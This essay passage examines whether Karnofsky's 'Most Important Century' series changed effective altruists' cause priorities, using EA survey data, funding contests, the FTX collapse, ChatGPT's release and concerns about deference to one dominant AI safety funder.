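Respondents to Moss and Schmiess's *EA Survey 2020* again rated global poverty highest on average, with AI and research on priorities tied for second. Support for global poverty had been falling since 2015, while support for AI had risen. Moss also reported that 57% of the people who had switched causes by 2019 had left global poverty, and that most switchers seemed to be moving to the long-term future.

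The first survey after the essays received about 3,000 responses in November and December 2022. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey* reports that global poverty and AI had the highest ratings, closely followed by biosecurity. By 2024, AI and global health were level. In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, based on about 1,850 responses, 35% called AI a top priority and 30% called global health one.

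AI gained support after the essays, but it had already been gaining support for years. Elsey and Moss describe a steady increase from 2019 to 2022. Ratings for biosecurity and nuclear security also rose sharply between 2020 and 2022, although Karnofsky's series was hardly about either. Covid and the war in Ukraine are more likely causes of those increases, and something other than the essays may have raised AI's ratings too.

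People joining and leaving the movement could also change the averages without anyone changing their mind. Moss reported that disagreement about causes was the second most common reason people gave in 2019 for losing interest in effective altruism. If supporters of global health leave more often, the people who remain will rate AI more highly on average.

Another sign that members may now support AI work for different reasons is that the rating for AI rose between 2022 and 2024, while agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The decline is very small, and people who care most about the far future still rate AI more highly than others do. But the decline fits the newer versions of Karnofsky's argument, which depend less on the far future.

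### Direct traces of the essays

In *The Most Important Century*, his introduction to the series, Karnofsky says he wants either more attention and investment for the idea or criticism that changes his mind. Garfinkel and Christiano replied with detailed criticism, and others checked his forecasts against the reports he cited.

Two funders also held contests for arguments against the beliefs behind the series. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI, but FTX collapsed before the fund could award them. Open Philanthropy then ran its own AI Worldviews Contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes. One of the two top prizes went to Halperin, Mazlish and Chow for their argument that interest rates don't reflect an expectation of transformative AI. Their argument directly challenged Open Philanthropy's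 view, but the contest covered only when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, not whether this is the most important century.

Career changes are much harder to trace. Readers who filled in Karnofsky's form about their skills didn't necessarily change jobs. The surveys of cause preferences don't compare people who read the essays with people who didn't. Even a reader who credits the series might have reached the same view through a podcast, a friend or 80,000 Hours, which had been recommending AI work for five years.

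### Cause and coincidence

Several other things happened soon after Karnofsky published in 2021:

- In February 2022 the Future Fund opened. It promised about $32 million to AI safety projects by August, though some of them may never have received the money.
- In August 2022 MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a widely publicised book on longtermism.
- In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt, which cut the money available to the movement and damaged its reputation.
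- At the end of that month, OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The FTX Foundation had given out $160 million by September 2022, according to *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, which guesses that 50% to 80% of the grants went to longtermist causes. That would be $80–128 million, two to three times the movement's AI spending in 2019. Rethink Priorities also ran its 2022 survey just as FTX collapsed and ChatGPT appeared, so the essays' effect on the results can't be separated from the effects of those events.

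The essays can't have caused the large grants that Open Philanthropy was already making based on the same beliefs. They also explain little of the growth since 2024, because the funder and 80,000 Hours both cite newer evidence about AI. The essays may have recruited people and made the idea more respectable within the movement, but nobody has measured either effect.

The essays' best-supported effect was to give critics a single version of the argument to read, cite or try to refute. That helps explain why so much of the debate about lock-in, bottlenecks and the odds of living at a decisive time refers to Karnofsky.

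### Deference to one funder

Critics inside the movement worry that people accept this worldview because a major funder holds it. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* calls Coefficient Giving the biggest AI safety funder by far. By an outside estimate, it provided 57% of the $111 million that went to the field in 2024. The funder's own figure for its spending is $168 million, which would raise its share to about 78% if everyone else's spending stayed the same.

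Researchers who need grants have a reason to agree with the people who award them, or at least to choose questions those people consider important. Karnofsky wanted more grant candidates who saw the world as he did, which gives this worry some support. A funder has to choose people who understand its goals, but if it mostly funds people who share its view, the number of experts who agree with it will grow whether or not the view is right.

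Critics also say the series is too loosely argued to attract good criticism. A sceptic must make a vague claim precise before showing what is wrong with it, which is a lot of work for little reward. Most sceptics don't bother, and believers may then take the lack of detailed objections as a sign that the argument is sound.

In 2022, 23% of effective altruists surveyed agreed that they should defer to mainstream experts on most topics, while 46% disagreed. In 2024, those who rated AI highly were more likely to reject such deference. People who reject it may think for themselves or may trust insiders instead, and the surveys don't show which.

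Open Philanthropy's main reply is that it set out to expose its reasoning to criticism. Carlsmith estimated in his report on power-seeking AI that the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 was about 5%, and Open Philanthropy published outside reviews with estimates from far below 1% to more than 75%. A funder that only wanted approval would be unlikely to publish such wide disagreement.

But each reviewer examined a single report, while the essays that combined the reports into one argument appeared as blog posts. The funder also chose which reports to have reviewed, and Roodman's projection wasn't among them. A panel chosen by someone else and asked to judge the whole argument would have been a better test.

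The surveys are stronger evidence against the charge that members simply follow their leaders. In December 2023 and January 2024, Rethink Priorities asked about 600 people how they would divide the movement's resources. On average they gave 29.7% to global health and 23.2% to AI, whereas the leaders' ideal in 2020 had been 9% and 28%. After two years of essays, books and grants, ordinary members still wanted to give global health about three times the leaders' share.

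Deference is probably a bigger problem among AI safety researchers, who depend most on Open Philanthropy, than in the movement as a whole. More donors would help. In 2024, about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed came from funders other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. But many of the new donors will have made their money at AI companies, and they may be even more certain than Karnofsky was that AI matters most.
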